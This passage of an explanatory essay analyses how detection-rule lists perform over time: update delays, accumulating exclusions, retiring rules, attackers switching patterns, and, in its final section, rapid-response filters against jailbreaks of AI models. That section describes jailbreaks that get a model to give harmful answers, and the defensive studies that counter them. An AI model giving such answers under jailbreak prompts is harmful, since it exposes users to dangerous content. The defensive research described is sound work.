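Because the bound applies to each period separately, an operator who replaces rules over time can catch more attacks than any fixed list of the same length. Suppose attackers use a different pattern each month for a year, with the same number of attacks each month. A fixed list of one rule catches at most 1/12 of the year's attacks. An operator who replaces the rule at the start of each month could catch them all.

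Let $w_t$ be the share of the year's attacks that falls in period t, and $\mathcal{D}_t$ the attack distribution in that period. If the list never holds more than n rules, then

$$R \le \sum_t w_t\, C_n(\mathcal{D}_t)$$

This ceiling is at least as high as the one for a fixed list, because the operator could choose the same n rules in every period. To reach this ceiling, the operator would need a rule for each new pattern as soon as attackers began to use it.

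### The cost of delay

If attackers use a pattern evenly for L hours and its rule arrives after d hours, the rule catches this share of the attacks:

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{L}\right)$$

With a two-hour delay, the rule catches 80% of the attacks if the pattern is in use for ten hours, and none if it is in use for one. Cutting the delay to one hour raises the catch rate for the ten-hour pattern to 90%, but the rule still catches no attacks that use the one-hour pattern.

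In its standard mode, the Chrome browser checked sites against a copy of Safe Browsing, Google's blocklist of dangerous websites. The copy was stored on the user's device and refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes. Li and Bawa (2024) announced in *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* that Chrome would instead check Google's own list in real time, because the average malicious site existed for less than 10 minutes and so could disappear before the copy was refreshed.

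The table shows how many visits the old method could have blocked if Google had listed each site the moment it appeared and visitors had arrived evenly.

| Lifetime of the site | Copy refreshed every 30 minutes | Copy refreshed every 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 17% | 8% |
| 1 hour | 75% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 97.5% | 95% |

With a refresh every 30 minutes, one falls within a site's ten minutes one time in three. When it does, on average half the site's visits come after it, so one visit in six overall comes after a refresh.

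Li and Bawa forecast that the change would block 25% more phishing attempts, which is far less than the gain that ten-minute lifetimes would suggest. Their forecast implies that the old method already blocked about 80% as many attempts as the new one would. The average lifetime may be a poor guide to how visits are distributed among sites. If 90 sites last one minute, 10 last 80 minutes, and all attract visitors at the same rate, the average lifetime is 8.9 minutes, but the ten long-lived sites get 90% of the visits. A copy refreshed every 30 minutes would block 73% of all visits.

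Google's second reason for moving the list to a server was that the list was growing rapidly and "not all devices have the resources necessary to maintain this growing list", as quoted by 9to5Google. A device with little memory limits n, so the move can raise the ceiling as well as shorten the delay. The expected 25% may include both effects.

Delays for intrusion-detection rules vary much more. In *Security*, Katz and Livshits compared the dates of Snort signatures with the disclosure dates of 176 vulnerabilities. Many signatures appeared on the day of disclosure, but a significant share appeared two weeks or more later. Many others appeared before disclosure, some more than a month before, because the rule writers had other sources of information.

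A late rule does worse than the formula predicts if most attacks come early. Katz and Livshits cite a finding that attacks on previously secret flaws rose by five orders of magnitude after disclosure. If attacks then halve each day, a rule that arrives two days late catches at most a quarter of them, however long the pattern remains in use.

### Exclusions accumulate

Maintainers also edit existing rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, they often add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule no longer raises an alert. For example, one rule flags the deletion of important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of Microsoft's Defender antivirus. Defender's upgrades kept triggering the rule, so a maintainer excluded deletions by the computer's own account.

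*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced such edits through nine years of SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that search computer logs for signs of an attack. Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 broader. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after maintainers added them.

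An exclusion changes neither n nor $C_n$, but it lowers recall if any attacks meet its condition. In the example of 100 attacks, if an exclusion lets through 4 of the 40 attacks of pattern A, the three best rules catch 66 attacks instead of 70. The operator sees fewer alerts but can't tell from the count alone whether any of the missing alerts were for real attacks.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because analysts usually review a rule after it raises an alert, and an exclusion removes the alerts that would have prompted a review. The study did not test this explanation, but it fits the timing of removals, about three quarters of which happened within a year and hardly any after two. Exclusions also lasted about as long on rules that were the only ones covering an attack technique as on rules that had backups. The first group had only 71 exclusions, though, so the comparison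 could have missed a modest difference.

One rule flags programs that load a Windows library used by both backup software and ransomware. Its maintainers added 27 exclusions, then rewrote three and kept the other 24. One exclusion covers everything in the Program Files folder, with a comment that users should replace the folder with the exact programs they run. That exclusion has not changed in three and a half years, and anyone who copies the rule without editing it will exclude the whole folder.

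Some exclusions barely reduce recall because attackers would struggle to meet their conditions. About a third of the file paths in exclusions are in protected system folders, but a program without special privileges could match 64% of the paths. The rules are public, so attackers can read the exclusions, although the study did not look for attacks that used them.

The counts are approximate because Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used a program to identify the revisions. One person checked a sample by hand and confirmed 48 of the 58 added exclusions that were clear enough to judge. The results describe a shared collection of rules, and a company may edit its own copy quite differently.

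### Retiring old rules

Katz and Livshits argue that operators should scale back rules for attacks that have become less common. They found that scanning time grew roughly in proportion to the number of rules in Snort, the antivirus program ClamAV and the Brave browser's ad blocker. Old rules can also keep raising false alarms long after the attacks have stopped.

A long list of signatures does not guarantee high recall either. Katz and Livshits quote SaneSecurity, which supplies extra signatures for ClamAV and claimed in 2016 that its list of just over 4,000 signatures detected 97% of malware, while ClamAV's own list of almost 250,000 detected 14%. These are a supplier's figures for its own product, but the bound allows such a result if the shorter list covers the patterns currently in use.

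An attack may have disappeared because a rule made it unprofitable, in which case dropping the rule may bring the attack back. If the attack became unprofitable for some other reason, the operator can drop the rule safely. Operators usually can't tell which is the case, so Katz and Livshits advise running old rules on a sample of events and increasing the sample if the attack returns. If a rule checks a random 10% of events, on average nine attacks get through before it catches one, and the chance that it misses 50 in a row is about 0.5%.

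In a simulation that used nine years of Snort signatures, this method reduced false positives by about 20% but missed what Katz and Livshits call a "moderate number" of attacks. They calibrated the simulation with Allodi's counts of attacks on consumers' computers. Missing nine attacks may be acceptable when thousands of similar ones are aimed at the public, but it could be disastrous if the first one steals a company's designs.

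### When blocked attackers try something else

Attackers may also change patterns because a rule has blocked them. Suppose a list catches 90% of attacks, the most its $C_n$ allows, and half of the blocked attackers switch successfully to a pattern it does not cover. The list finally stops 45% of attackers. If a share s of blocked attackers switch successfully, then

$$\text{share of attackers finally stopped} = (1-s)\,R$$

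Recall calculated from the operator's records would hide much of this loss. If 100 attackers each make one attempt and 45 of them make a second, the list flags 90 of 145 attempts, for a recall of 62%, even though 55 of the 100 attackers have succeeded.

In the extreme case, m patterns serve the attacker equally well and switching between them takes no effort. If the attacker knows the list of rules and it covers fewer than m patterns, it stops no attacks, because the attacker picks a pattern that is not on it. If the operator instead chooses n of the patterns at random and keeps them secret, each attempt has an n/m chance of being stopped, whichever pattern the attacker picks. The operator cannot guarantee a higher chance, because an attacker who also picks at random has an n/m chance of being stopped by any list of n rules.

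Secrecy helps much less if the attacker can try again. With 90 rules for 100 patterns, a secret list stops a single attempt 90% of the time, but if the attacker makes ten attempts, each with a different pattern, it stops all of them only 33% of the time. Drawing a new random list before each attempt raises this only to 35%.

Some patterns are usually worth more to the attacker than others. Suppose three patterns would earn the attacker $100,000, $50,000 and $25,000, and the operator can run only one rule.

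| Operator's choice | Attacker's best average gain |
|---|---|
| No rule | $100,000 |
| A known rule for the most valuable pattern | $50,000 |
| A secret rule, for the first pattern with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3 | $33,333 |

The last row is the lowest value the operator can achieve, because covering either pattern more often would make the other more profitable for the attacker.

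The known rule in the middle row has zero recall because the attacker avoids it, but it still halves the attacker's gain. If an operator retired the rule because it produced no alerts, that gain would return to $100,000.

### Why many attackers keep their old methods

Switching to a new exploit usually takes work, and Allodi's "Law of the Work-Averse Attacker" holds that attackers stick with an exploit that works. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) turned this idea into a mathematical model and found that an exploit typically lasted two years before a new one replaced it. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) developed the model further.

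In a simplified example, an attacker earns $1 a year from each computer an exploit can break into, and there are 100,000 possible targets. A new exploit would work on all of them for a year but costs $60,000. While the old exploit still works on 70,000 computers, the new one would bring in only $30,000 more, so the attacker waits. Once security updates leave fewer than 40,000 computers vulnerable to the old exploit, the new one is worth buying.

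Allodi and colleagues tested the model on Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers. They compared pairs of attacks on similar computers at different times. The later attack was more likely to use the old vulnerability than a new one if it came within about 800 days of the first. About 20% of pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

In the main exception to the model, attackers used exploits for two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, although the model predicts that one would be enough. This exception still supports the model because the code for one exploit was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second took almost no work to make. The results for server software were mixed, and the model explained only about 10% of the variation in the number of computers attacked. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations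 for the slow turnover, such as a shortage of people able to write exploits. Their data are more than a decade old and concern mass attacks, so they provide little evidence about groups that pursue a single valuable target.

These findings suggest that s is small for many rules, but only if few of the attacker's targets use the rule. In the simplified example, a company that protects 500 computers leaves the old exploit working on 69,500 others, so the attacker still has no reason to buy a new one and the company's rule keeps working. If all 70,000 vulnerable computers installed the rule at once, the old exploit would earn nothing and the attacker would switch immediately. Symantec's products had detected the attacks in its records, so attackers evidently kept using exploits that those products recognised, presumably because the exploits still worked on enough other computers. We cannot tell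 from the data what the attackers would have done if every target had used the same rules.

The effort of switching also depends on what the rule tests. Allodi and colleagues assume that attackers can disguise a malicious program automatically in minutes, whereas a new exploit requires skilled work. A blocked attacker can therefore get past a blocklist of file hashes with almost no effort, but may find it too much work to get past a rule that covers the vulnerability. They note that they would need to revise their model if defenders widely adopted detectors that recognised every variant of an attack.

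### Rapid response for AI models

Developers of AI models have tried to update their defences faster and to make it harder for attackers to switch methods. The attacks they face include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. Because no defence had stopped every jailbreak, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers watch for successful ones and use each to block others like it.

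Researchers compared five ways of updating a filter to block six jailbreak strategies. They gave the defence a few successful examples of each strategy, and a language model wrote up to 1,000 similar prompts per strategy to use in the updates. The researchers then measured how often new jailbreaks still succeeded, averaged over three language models.

The best method retrained the filter, itself a small language model. After one example of each strategy, this method cut the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of altered versions that the filter had not seen by 93.6%. Without the extra prompts, 12% of all the test jailbreaks succeeded against the retrained filter, compared with about 1.3% when the language model wrote as many extra prompts as the test allowed. The retrained filter refused few additional harmless requests.

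Another of the five methods, the closest to ordinary detection rules, had a language model write regular expressions. These also cut the attack success rate more than 15-fold on the original strategies after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the retrained filter did.

Peng and colleagues fixed the altered versions in advance, so nobody in the test was responding to the updated filter. Defences tested on a fixed set of attacks generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them. The test also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Even if it can, the first few users get harmful answers before the update arrives. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response better suited to cases where each failure does little harm than to cases where a single answer could be catastrophic.

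Later systems automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that looks for prompts unlike those in its training data and learns from them. It needed a median of 2 update steps to reach its best performance against a new kind of attack, while LlamaGuard, an existing filter, needed 4. The number of steps does not measure how long users would wait for protection.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how long it takes to update a filter in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Once staff confirm a new threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples. Half are harmless requests, some very similar to the harmful ones, so that the filter does not learn to block a whole topic or style of writing. The system then retrains and tests the filter. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of staff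 time. The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand, spread over a few days to a couple of weeks.

A jailbreak used at a steady rate for ten days would therefore face the updated filter for at least 90% of that time, whereas a manual update that took two weeks would arrive after the jailbreak was no longer in use. This estimate excludes the time before staff confirm the threat. Ming and colleagues report that the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff taking over, but these are the company's own results.

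Finding a threat may take longer than retraining. Ming and colleagues point out that AdaptiveGuard learns only from prompts that look unusual, so it may never learn from harmful requests in ordinary language. Their own system searches for conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, but alerts staff only after finding at least 30 similar ones. A rarer kind of harmful request could go unnoticed unless a customer reports it.
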